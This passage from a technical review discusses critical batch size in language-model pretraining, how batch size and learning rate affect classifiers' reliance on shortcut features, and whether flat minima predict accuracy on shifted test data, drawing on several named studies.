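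The OLMo measurements give another reason for caution. Merrill and colleagues show that if the critical batch size grew as the square root of training time, the best fixed batch size for a whole run would be about two thirds of the final critical batch size, and would also grow as the square root of the run's length. But the OLMo models' critical batch size levelled off, and if it stays level, the best fixed batch size will also stop growing.

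The two methods give different batch sizes even within the range of the OLMo experiments. For a run of 608 billion tokens, the fitted law gives a batch of about 6 million tokens, while branching gave 17 million late in training. They differ partly because the law describes a batch size that stays fixed for the whole run, including the early phase when only small batches are efficient.

The branching method's tolerance of 0.01 probably also contributes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, doubling the data from about 6 billion to 12 billion tokens lowered the target loss of the 302-million-weight model by 0.06. After 300 billion tokens, a branch of 2 billion adds less than 1% more data. Even if another doubling still lowered the loss by 0.06, the branch would lower it by only about 0.0006. A large batch could make no progress and still be within 0.01 of the others. Late in training, the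 method therefore mainly detects batch sizes that noticeably raise the loss, and it may miss those that waste data.

Moderately exceeding the fitted limit seems to raise the loss only slightly. For 10.4 billion tokens, the law gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports that, with that much data and a tuned learning rate, the best losses for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens were within 0.001 of each other, and the best loss for a batch of 2 million was within 0.004. *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion for another family of optimizers, that large batches remain efficient if the learning rate and sequence length change with them.

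### Why the gradient noise scale can mislead

Estimating the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale, the ratio of noise to signal in the gradient, would take less compute because it needs no extra training. But when Merrill and colleagues measured the noise scale on the OLMo models, it was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they found by branching. For the 7B model, the two also changed differently during training.

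The theory behind the noise scale assumes plain SGD. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the noise in the raw gradient does not directly describe the noise in the update.

The simple version of the noise scale also assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. Suppose a model has two weights. The loss has a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, the gradients are 0.1 and 1, and the noise variance is 100 for both. The simple noise scale is

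(100 + 100) / (0.1² + 1²) ≈ 198

The full version weights each term by its curvature:

(100 × 100 + 1 × 100) / (100 × 0.1² + 1 × 1²) = 5,050

The simple estimate is about 25 times too low. This is plausible because training quickly reduces the gradient in steep directions, while the noise there remains. Aach and colleagues suggest that language models have especially uneven curvature because some words are common and many are rare.

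Tao and colleagues also treat the simple noise scale only as a rough guide to where larger batches stop helping. They add that even an accurate estimate of the critical batch size does not determine the learning rate.

Aach and colleagues found a much smaller discrepancy than Merrill and colleagues did. Their 178 language-model runs used models of 22 million to 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text. The noise scale was again too low, but not by orders of magnitude, and it remained too low when they changed the permitted overhead from 20% to 10%, 30% or 50%. They suggest that branching measures something closer to the maximum stable batch size, which is the largest batch that can still reach a given loss, however much extra data it needs. The loose tolerance late in training supports this interpretation.

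The noise scale also depends on the learning rate, so a developer who measures it in a poorly tuned run could choose the wrong batch size. Aach and colleagues kept the model and batch size fixed and saw the noise scale vary by nearly a factor of ten when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and by 16.

Aach and colleagues found that small and large models had similar noise scales and critical batch sizes at equal training loss, and concluded that both quantities depend mainly on the loss. Zhang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. When they enlarged the model with the data fixed, the target loss fell from 3.37 to 3.06 and the critical batch size rose by about a quarter. When they increased the data with the model fixed, the target loss fell by a similar amount, from 3.27 to 2.94, but their law implies that the critical batch size rose about 3.5-fold. The amount of training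 therefore seems to affect the critical batch size beyond its effect on the loss.

### Training with one sequence at a time

Many practitioners have found very small batches unstable, though even a batch of one sequence should work if all batches below the critical size use data equally well. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this instability to β2, a setting of the Adam optimizer.

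Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. At every update, it multiplies this average by β2 and adds 1 − β2 times the new squared gradient. With β2 = 0.95, the influence of an old gradient halves about every 13.5 updates. That is about 6,900 sequences with batches of 512, but fewer than 14 with batches of one, which makes the average fluctuate too much to be useful.

Marek and colleagues instead keep the half-life constant in tokens. When the batch size changes from B to B′, the new setting is

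new β2 = (old β2)^(B′/B)

Reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to one raises β2 from 0.95 to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. With this adjustment, training was stable at a batch size of one. Marek and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, and the smaller batches no longer did worse.

They then searched many settings for a model with 30 million weights, trained on 600 million tokens. All four optimizers they tried reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch size and did worse as it grew towards 4,096 sequences. The largest batches were well above the critical size for so little data, which is about 450 sequences according to the law fitted by Zhang and colleagues.

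Marek and colleagues trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, using Adam with a tuned learning rate, and reached the same loss with a batch of one as with a batch of 512. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, Adam did better with a batch of one than with 512, but this comparison is less reliable because they used standard, untuned settings for the large batch.

The best batch size may still be larger than one in other settings. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula for the loss under which an intermediate batch size can be best, unlike some earlier formulas, under which a batch of one is always best.

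In the GPT-2 comparison, the two batch sizes reach equal losses even though the variance of the noise in each gradient differs by a factor of 512. This agrees with Vyas and colleagues' finding that noise brings no lasting benefit in a single pass over the data. It also suggests that noise does no lasting harm when the optimizer's settings are suitable.

Small batches were also much less sensitive to those settings. With a batch of one, the loss stayed close to its best across the range of learning rates that Marek and colleagues tested, while at large batch sizes it rose sharply as the learning rate moved away from its best value. The best learning rate increased only about threefold between batches of one and 1,024 sequences, whereas the square-root rule would have raised it 32-fold.

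### Comparing recent training runs with the estimates

Developers of large models have reason to use large batches even when small ones would use data equally well. Marek and colleagues note that each chip needs at least several hundred tokens per batch to work efficiently, so a large cluster can need a batch of many millions of tokens.

Tao and colleagues, for example, trained a model with batches of up to 24 million tokens. The model has 23 billion weights and uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token. It trained on 2.07 trillion tokens, and the batch reached its final size after about 1.4 trillion.

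The law fitted by Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 11 million tokens for training on 2.07 trillion tokens. The final batch was more than twice that size, and larger than the 17 million at which the critical size of the OLMo models levelled off. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model, described in the previous section, on about 1 trillion tokens and ended with batches of up to 17 million tokens. The law gives about 7.5 million for that run.

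These runs exceeded the stricter batch-size limit, at which training needs 20% more data, but stayed below the older limit, which is about five times as high. The formulas from the first section imply that using a batch of 24 million tokens throughout Tao and colleagues' run would require nearly 50% more data than the minimum. The run probably needed less extra data than that, because its batch was small early on, when large batches waste the most data. Tao and colleagues do not report a small-batch version of the run, so the amount of extra data remains an estimate.

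Neither run produced a frontier model, so they cannot show whether frontier training exceeds the critical batch size. The extrapolated law puts the stricter limit at about 22 million tokens per batch for a run on 10 trillion tokens. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* notes that developers have not disclosed how they choose batch-size schedules for large models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they try to stay below such a limit.

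### Similar loss but different scores on questions

Merrill and colleagues also tested their three models on 13 sets of tasks, including science questions, mathematics problems and short programs. They measured how many bits per byte of text each model would need to encode the correct answer. A lower number means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

| Schedule | Bits per byte after pretraining | Bits per byte after mid-training |
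|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 1.0112 | 0.9999 |
| Warmup | 1.0316 | 1.0076 |
| Large batch | 1.0571 | 1.0193 |

The small-batch model did best at both points and the large-batch model did worst, although the small-batch model had the highest training loss after pretraining. Merrill and colleagues conclude that warmup does not harm performance on such tasks, because the warmup model was broadly competitive once they also considered its loss on two general text collections. But on the task questions alone, models that spent more of their training at larger batch sizes scored worse.

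These differences could come from chance, since each schedule was run only once. Mid-training also reduced the gap between the small and large batches from 0.046 to 0.019. If the differences are real, noise is only one possible cause, because the small-batch model also received four times as many updates as the large-batch model.

The task scores do not show how the models reach their answers. None of these pretraining studies tested whether models relied on shortcuts, and none measured dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. Their estimates of the critical batch size show how large a batch can be before the loss gets worse, but the features a model relies on could change at a smaller batch size or not at all.

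## Shortcut features, learning rate and batch size

Training settings may affect how much an image classifier relies on shortcut features, such as a background colour. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* by adding shortcuts to image datasets and training classifiers on them at different learning rates.

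### Planted shortcuts at low and high learning rates

In their version of Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit appears in its own colour in 97.5% of the training images. In the other 2.5%, or about 1,500 of 60,000 images, the colour contradicts the label. The digit's shape always gives the right label. In the test images, colour is unrelated to the digit, so a network that used only colour would be right about 10% of the time.

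The other datasets are built the same way. In Double MNIST, the left digit sets the label and a brighter digit on the right usually matches it. In MNIST-CIFAR, a photograph sets the label and an attached digit usually matches it. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the type of distortion usually corresponds to the object.

Barsbey and colleagues used plain SGD with batches of 100 and a constant learning rate, and trained until the network classified every training image correctly. They tried higher learning rates until training broke down or accuracy dropped sharply. The table gives ResNet-18's lowest and highest test accuracy within each range of learning rates.

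| Data | Images contradicting the shortcut | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 10% | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. All these networks fitted their training images perfectly, and their accuracy differed only when the shortcut stopped working.

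The effect was larger in larger networks. On Colored MNIST, accuracy varied by about 3 percentage points in a small fully connected network but by 31 points in ResNet-50. On Double MNIST, ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%.

Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs with natural shortcuts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour is a shortcut for gender. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut for whether a bird lives on water or land. They measured accuracy on the group of images where the network did worst, such as land birds in front of water. When they fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on CelebA with a variant of Adam, this accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the effect does not depend on plain SGD or artificial images.

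A high learning rate seems to matter mainly at the start. In a test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Barsbey and colleagues began training at a rate of 0.1 and later lowered it to 0.001. Nearly all the benefit came from the first 1,000 updates. With batches of 100, that many updates take two passes through the data, but with batches of 5,000, two passes contain only 20 updates.

### How confident errors weaken a shortcut

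Barsbey and colleagues propose that every network learns the shortcut first, and that large steps then make the network very confident in it. The network is then confidently wrong on the few images that contradict the shortcut. These errors dominate the gradient and push the network away from the shortcut.

Two images are enough to show how this works. Suppose zeros are usually red and ones usually green. A network has learned to go by colour, and its score for the answer that the colour suggests is higher than its score for the other answer by k. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so

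loss on a red zero = ln(1 + e^(−k))

loss on a green zero = ln(1 + e^k)

As k rises from 1 to 5 and the network becomes more confident, the loss on the red zero falls from 0.31 to 0.007, while the loss on the green zero rises from 1.31 to 5.007. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that if all of a network's scores are multiplied by k, the ratio of the loss on contradicting examples to the loss on agreeing ones grows roughly as k × e^(αk), where α depends on the network's original margin.

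The gradient matters more than the loss, because it decides which way the weights move. The red zero pushes k up with strength 1/(1 + e^k), and the green zero pushes it down with strength 1/(1 + e^(−k)). Now take 40 images, of which one contradicts the colour rule, as in Colored MNIST:

| k | Total push towards colour (39 images) | Push away from colour (1 image) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.73 |
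| 5 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

The two sides balance at k = ln(39), or about 3.7, where the network is 97.5% confident in the colour rule. This matches how often the rule works in training. With small steps, the network reaches this confidence gradually and can then memorize the contradicting images one by one while keeping the colour rule for everything else. Large steps push it past the balance point, where one contradicting image outweighs 39 images that follow the rule, and each update weakens the rule.

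In support of this account, Barsbey and colleagues recorded how much of the loss in a batch came from contradicting images. The higher this share rose during training, the better the network did on the test images. This correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, since the learning rate could affect both.

Focal loss is a more direct test because it gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. On Colored MNIST, tuning its strength raised accuracy to 91.8%, about as high as tuning the learning rate did. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy reached only 40.4% with focal loss, compared with 47.5% from tuning the learning rate. Extra weight on errors therefore seems to explain much of the benefit of tuning the learning rate on Colored MNIST, but less of it on MNIST-CIFAR.

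### What Barsbey and colleagues found for batch size

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings of ResNet-18, including batch size. The table shows the range of test accuracy for each.

| Data | Varying the learning rate | Varying the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.3% to 92.2% | 68.4% to 90.3% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 24.3% to 47.5% | 26.0% to 46.2% |
| Double MNIST | 88.1% to 96.4% | 85.4% to 96.6% |

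Batch size made about as much difference as the learning rate. The paper's supplement lists batch sizes from 0.01 to 0.3333, which makes sense only as one divided by the batch size, from 100 images down to three. The lowest figures in the last column also nearly match the lowest in the earlier table (68.3%, 26.2% and 85.4%), where the batch size was 100. The improvement therefore almost certainly came from smaller batches.

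Measurements of the networks' internals followed accuracy less closely. One of them, class selectivity, is high when individual units respond strongly to a single class. On Double MNIST, it ranged from 0.529 to 0.631 across learning rates but was lower across batch sizes, from 0.375 to 0.471. Two networks can therefore resist the shortcut about equally well even if they have learned different features.

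If 100 was the largest batch size tested, these experiments cover only the small end of the scale. They show that a batch of 100 can be worse than a batch of three, but extrapolating to batches of thousands requires a theory of why this happens.

### Large batches with and without a higher learning rate

In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that attributes the benefit to SGD's implicit regularization, which becomes stronger with higher learning rates and smaller batches. They prove that SGD suppresses reliance on the shortcut in linear models, and report the same effect in deep networks. In their analysis, full-batch gradient descent lacks this benefit and may even increase reliance on shortcuts.

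*The Silent Helper* reports that stronger implicit regularization also improves accuracy on the worst-performing group, and that better overall generalization does not fully explain the improvement. Smith and colleagues, who derived the penalty that batch updates add to the loss, found that accuracy on ordinary test images depended mainly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B.

That penalty discourages solutions in which examples push the weights in different directions. This happens in a network that uses colour, because red zeros strengthen the colour rule and green zeros weaken it. If the network recognizes shape instead, all the examples can push the weights in the same direction.

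Small batches produce this pressure because their make-up varies. With 2.5% contradicting images, about 93% of batches of three contain none. When one appears, it makes up at least a third of the batch. At k = 1, it pushes away from colour with strength 0.73, while the two other images push towards colour with a combined 0.54, so the update weakens the colour rule long before the network is overconfident. A batch of 10,000 always contains about 250 contradicting images, and at k = 1 the combined push from the other 9,750 is much stronger. The average push is the same at both batch sizes, so any benefit of small batches must come from how much the push varies between batches.

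For large batches, the theories make different predictions depending on the learning rate. Suppose a developer raises the batch size from 100 to 10,000.

- If the learning rate stays at 0.001, η/B falls by a factor of 100. The implicit penalty nearly disappears, and the steps are no larger than before. Both explanations then predict at least as much reliance on the shortcut, and the penalty explanation predicts more.
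- If the learning rate rises to 0.1, as under the linear scaling rule, η/B stays the same. The penalty is as strong as before, so reliance on the shortcut should not change much. But each step is now up to 100 times larger, and if large steps make the network overconfident in the shortcut, its reliance should fall.

A large-batch network could therefore rely on shortcuts more or less than a small-batch network, depending on its learning rate. A comparison that reports batch size without the learning rate provides little evidence about shortcuts. The learning rate can also be raised only as long as training remains stable.

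Related theory supports the role of η/B, although for an easier problem than removing shortcuts. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) studied inputs with irrelevant components. They proved that small-batch SGD shrinks the first-layer weights on these components, with a strength proportional to η/B, whereas full-batch training needs an explicit penalty to do so. Networks trained with different batch sizes reached similar losses, but those trained with smaller batches identified the relevant inputs more clearly. A shortcut is harder to remove than an irrelevant input because it helps predict the training labels.

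### Why networks learn the shortcut first

All of these explanations assume that the network learns the shortcut before the real rule. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied what makes a network likely to rely on one feature over another in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguished a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

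Hermann and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with two features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut gave it at most that often. Both features were mixed into an input of 100 numbers, and the shortcut's signal was up to 64 times as large as the core feature's. They measured how much more each trained network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. When the shortcut's signal was large enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even if it was less reliable.

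The size of the signal matters so much because it affects both the gradient and the output. If a feature enters the input multiplied by a, the gradient for its weight is a times as large, and each change in the weight moves the output a times as far. The network's use of the feature therefore grows a² times as fast at first, or about 4,000 times as fast when a = 64.

An early advantage does not have to be permanent, though. Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce bias, and deeper networks were more biased. Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the network favoured its colour even if the square's colour was more reliable. This may help explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which fill more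 of the image than the object does.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out mathematically what happens after the head start. An input in their problem is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), so neither number alone helps predict it. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

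In a network with one hidden layer, training goes through two main phases:

1. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar rate, but from a starting push that is smaller by a factor of about √d.
2. The network becomes confident in the shortcut. The agreeing examples, which are nearly all of the data, now have almost no loss and so produce almost no gradient. XOR learning slows by a factor of about e^(−γ), where γ is the network's average margin.

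LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on examples that agree with the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it. This happens even when the network trains on about as much data as it would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires a batch size larger than d × log⁶(d)/θ², where θ is the initial size of the weights, and the simulations used batches of 5,000 for inputs of 100 numbers. Batches this large leave little noise in the gradient, so noise cannot explain why the network is drawn to the shortcut. But the proof doesn't compare batch sizes, so it leaves open whether small batches would let the network escape the shortcut.

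It also requires contradicting examples to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log(d) as the inputs get longer. In simulations with a larger λ, some units began to learn XOR after about 500 updates and eventually overtook the shortcut, although other units retained it. For a simplified network with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the shortcut's margin settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance point as in the colour example. XOR then grows exponentially at the rate

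R = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

per unit of training time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do, so the real rule needs more than four times as long to catch up in the second case.

Batch size can therefore matter in a third way, which does not involve noise. With a batch ten times as large and the same learning rate, training on the same data takes a tenth as many steps and may end before the model relies more on the real rule than on the shortcut.

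More training reduces reliance on a shortcut only if some examples contradict it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on collages of a digit and a photograph, both of which always predicted the label. During training, the networks came to rely mainly on the digit, the simpler of the two. When no examples contradict the shortcut, as in this data, a large-batch run with fewer updates might even end up relying on it less.

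### When regularization favours the shortcut

The evidence that implicit regularization reduces shortcut use comes mainly from SGD, and other optimizers can behave differently. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), small networks learned to tell zeros from ones and twos, with a coloured patch in the corner as the shortcut. When the colours were switched at test time, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the images correctly. It agreed with a linear model 95.5% of the time. The network trained with Adam agreed with the linear model less often, which suggests it had learned a more complex rule.

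A preference for simple features helps only if the simple feature is the right one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows this with images of handwritten digits that have a pixel added. SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, while Muon learns several at once. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was dominant, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then relied on the pixel.

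Batch size affects this preference too. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that noise from small batches makes Muon learn features one after another, as SGD does, whereas full-batch Muon learns them in parallel. In experiments on vision and language models, smaller batches led to simpler internal representations. Together, the two Muon results suggest that when a shortcut is strong, a larger batch could make Muon rely on it less, the opposite of what Mirzaie and colleagues found for SGD.

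Explicit regularization can also increase reliance on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Without the penalty and with enough data, the model hardly uses the shortcut. Strengthening the penalty increases reliance on the shortcut over a range of strengths that includes the one with the lowest error on ordinary test data.

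An example with two features shows why. Suppose the target equals the core feature x, and the shortcut y has a correlation of 0.9 with x. Both features have variance 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 on x and 0 on y. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, they become 0.725 and 0.225. Splitting the weight between two similar features makes the predictions somewhat less accurate but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.58.

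Deep classifiers do not necessarily behave like this example. When Barsbey and colleagues varied the same kind of penalty on Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 89.7%, and it reached up to 94.3% when they combined the penalty with a high learning rate. SGD's implicit penalty also acts on gradients rather than weights. Still, regularization does not guarantee robustness, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the model and on what the penalty measures.

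### Accidental correlations and wrong labels

Small batches can also create correlations that the full dataset lacks. Suppose half the images in a dataset carry a watermark, and half the questions about them have the answer "yes", independently of the watermark. In a batch of four, the chance that the watermark matches the answer in every case or in none is one in eight. In a batch of 32, the chance is about one in two billion.

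Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out Your Album!*, studied whether models pick up such accidents. They fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion weights each that answer questions about images, after adding invented usernames and ID numbers to half the images. They compared the gradients of the same batch with and without this text, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the gradients point in the same direction. On one dataset, the similarity was 0.784 for a batch of one, 0.811 for four and 0.846 for eight. Similarity was also higher at the larger batch sizes on the other four datasets.

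This is weak evidence that small batches teach shortcuts. Ju and colleagues reset the model after each update, so the scores describe only single updates, and averaging over more images would make almost any random disturbance look smaller. An accidental correlation in one batch is also as likely to be reversed as repeated in the next. They did find that models retained traces of the text. Using one model's internal states, a simple classifier could separate usernames seen in training from new ones with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 85.5% before fine-tuning. But they trained those models with batches of 32 and did not compare batch sizes, and the models never gave a correct ID number when asked.

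The evidence favors large batches more clearly when some training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to MNIST. With 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, a convolutional network still reached more than 90% accuracy on clean test images. They separately compared batch sizes from 32 to 256 and found that larger batches made training more robust to wrong labels.

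Rolnick and colleagues attribute this to the effects of the random labels roughly canceling in a large batch, which leaves the small surplus of right labels to determine the update. With 20 random labels for each correct one, the right label appears on about 14% of the images of a digit and each wrong label on about 10%. To imitate an infinitely large batch, they trained on a loss function that averaged out the effect of the random labels in advance. Accuracy then did not fall as the share of wrong labels grew.

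Shortcuts do not cancel in this way because they favour the same answer batch after batch. A large batch therefore removes accidental errors but reproduces consistent biases in the data more faithfully.

The two problems also call for opposite learning rates. A network that classifies by colour makes the same kind of confident error on a mislabelled red zero as on an image that contradicts the colour rule. A high learning rate that gives such errors more influence would also amplify the effect of wrong labels. In the planted-shortcut data of Barsbey and colleagues, the core feature always matched the label, so learning from the errors was safe. Rolnick and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as wrong labels became more common.

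## Sharpness and accuracy on new distributions

Large-batch training often produces sharper solutions, which would be a reason to distrust the resulting models if sharp solutions did worse on unfamiliar inputs. The 2016 experiments could not test this because their test data came from the same sources as their training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues later measured sharpness in much larger models and compared it with accuracy on data from other sources.

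### Why flatness might help

The usual argument treats the loss on new data as the training loss at slightly different weights. *ZENITH* (2026) puts this in a formula. If new data shift the whole loss surface sideways by a vector Δ, a model at a minimum of the training loss suffers

extra loss ≤ ½ × (largest curvature) × |Δ|²

so a flatter minimum has a smaller worst case. *ZENITH* assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) extends the idea to other distributions and argues that sharper minima are more vulnerable to a change of domain.

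Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object that nothing justifies assuming that new data shifts the loss sideways. If two models have one weight each and are at minima with curvatures of 1 and 100, a sideways shift of 0.1 raises their losses by 0.005 and 0.5, so the flat model does better. But new data might instead tilt the loss by adding 0.1 times the weight. This moves each minimum, and the models' losses exceed the new minimum values by 0.005 and 0.00005, so the flat model is further from the best it could do.

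Chen and colleagues, building on earlier work, do find a link between flatness and robustness to small changes in the input. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Changing x by δ has the same effect on that example as changing W by Wδxᵀ/|x|², because both add Wδ to the layer's output. So if small changes to the weights barely affect the network's output, small changes to the input barely affect it either, though the exact bound also depends on the size of the weights and inputs.

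This is a reason to expect flat networks to tolerate slight noise in an image, but little reason to expect them to tolerate larger changes, such as replacing photographs with sketches. A network that classifies digits by colour could tolerate slight noise and still fail when the colours change.

### Three collections of transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues first studied three collections of models from earlier projects:

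- **Vision transformers.** These networks process an image as a sequence of patches. The 56 models had trained on ImageNet from scratch with different image augmentation, weight decay, dropout and final learning rates. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- **CLIP models.** CLIP is a model pretrained on images and their captions. The collection contained the original and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, including the learning rate and length of training.
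- **BERT models.** BERT is a language model. The 50 copies had learned from a dataset called MNLI to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

The shifted image tests included ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers mislabel) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings). For BERT, the shifted test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although both contain the same words.

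Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly measured adaptive sharpness, which avoids Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection. For the image models, they let each weight move by up to 0.2% of its own size and searched for the largest rise in training loss. They also measured the average rise under random changes.

They computed each measure with and without normalizing the network's output scores, because a confident network can look flat. Suppose a two-class classifier has one weight, w, and gives the right answer a score of w. The curvature of its loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer, and the adaptive version multiplies this by w². Increasing w from 2 to 4 changes no answers, but the adaptive curvature falls from 0.42 to 0.28. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes this effect.

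### Correlations inside and outside the training distribution

To compare sharpness with test error, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. It looks at every pair of models and checks whether the sharper one has the higher error. Without ties,

τ = (pairs where the sharper model has the higher error − pairs where it has the lower error) / all pairs

The 56 vision transformers form 1,540 pairs. If the flatter model had the lower error in every pair, τ would be 1. A value of −0.42 means the sharper model had the lower error in 71% of pairs. The table gives the correlations for the main measure.

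| Models and measure | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, normalized | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Vision transformers, not normalized | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| CLIP, normalized | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| CLIP, not normalized | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |

For the vision transformers, sharpness either had almost no relation to error or was higher in models with lower error. For the CLIP models, sharpness predicted error poorly on ImageNet itself, and the sharper models tended to do better on all four shifted tests.

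Flatter models did tend to do better on one measure, which used normalized scores and random changes to the weights. Its correlations for the 56 vision transformers were between 0.29 and 0.46 on every test. But the same measure gave negative correlations for 54 similar models pretrained on a larger image collection. For the CLIP models on ImageNet-R, the correlation went from −0.36 to 0.26 when the random changes became four times as large. A researcher would therefore have to know in advance which measure and which size of change to trust.

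The BERT results are the most direct evidence about shortcuts. All 50 models did about equally well on MNLI, but their error rates on one part of HANS ranged from about 45% to 95%. Some had apparently learned to rely on overlapping words much more than others, although only the random seed differed. Sharpness did not identify the models that relied on them most. The worst-case measures had weak negative correlations with error on HANS (−0.24 to −0.07), so sharper models did slightly better, if anything. The average-case measures were less consistent, with correlations from −0.58 to 0.24.

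### Learning rate as a common cause

The learning rate could plausibly explain the CLIP results without sharpness itself improving robustness. A higher learning rate tends to produce a flatter solution and, in fine-tuning, also changes the pretrained model more. CLIP's original features came from a much larger and more varied dataset than ImageNet, and they work better on sketches and unusual photographs. A low learning rate preserves more of these features and also leaves the model sharper, so sharpness and robustness rise together.

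A network trained from scratch has no robust features to preserve, and a high learning rate can help, as it did in the experiments with planted shortcuts. Sharpness can therefore have opposite relations to accuracy in the two cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and weight decay also affect how noisy SGD is. Studies that vary these hyperparameters may look like independent tests of flatness, but they mostly repeat the same test.

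They also ran a more controlled experiment, in case the weak correlations came from using transformers, a large dataset or models that had not reached a minimum. They trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. The runs differed in learning rate, image augmentation, whether pairs of images were blended, and whether training used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is meant to lead training towards flat regions. At each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

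Among ResNets with the same augmentation and blending, flatter networks had clearly lower test error. Across all the ResNets together, the correlation was only 0.30 with normalized scores and −0.36 without. Four hypothetical networks show how this can happen:

| Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 8% |
| No | 2 | 9% |
| Yes | 5 | 4% |
| Yes | 6 | 5% |

The flatter network is more accurate within each group, but the sharper network is more accurate in all four comparisons between groups. The overall correlation between flatness and accuracy is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33.

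The comparison within groups matters more for batch size, because an experimenter who varies only the batch size also keeps the augmentation fixed. This comparison is the best evidence here for the older view, but it concerns ResNets tested on ordinary images. The pattern was less clear on artificially corrupted images, and the vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups. Their overall correlation without normalization was −0.68 on ordinary images and −0.63 on corrupted ones.

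### Why the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues then studied a model simple enough to work out which kind of flatness should help. Its prediction is the sum of u_i × v_i × x_i over all inputs x_i, so it is a linear rule with coefficients β_i = u_i × v_i. For inputs that are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and with a suitable adjustment for the sizes of the weights, they show that near a minimum

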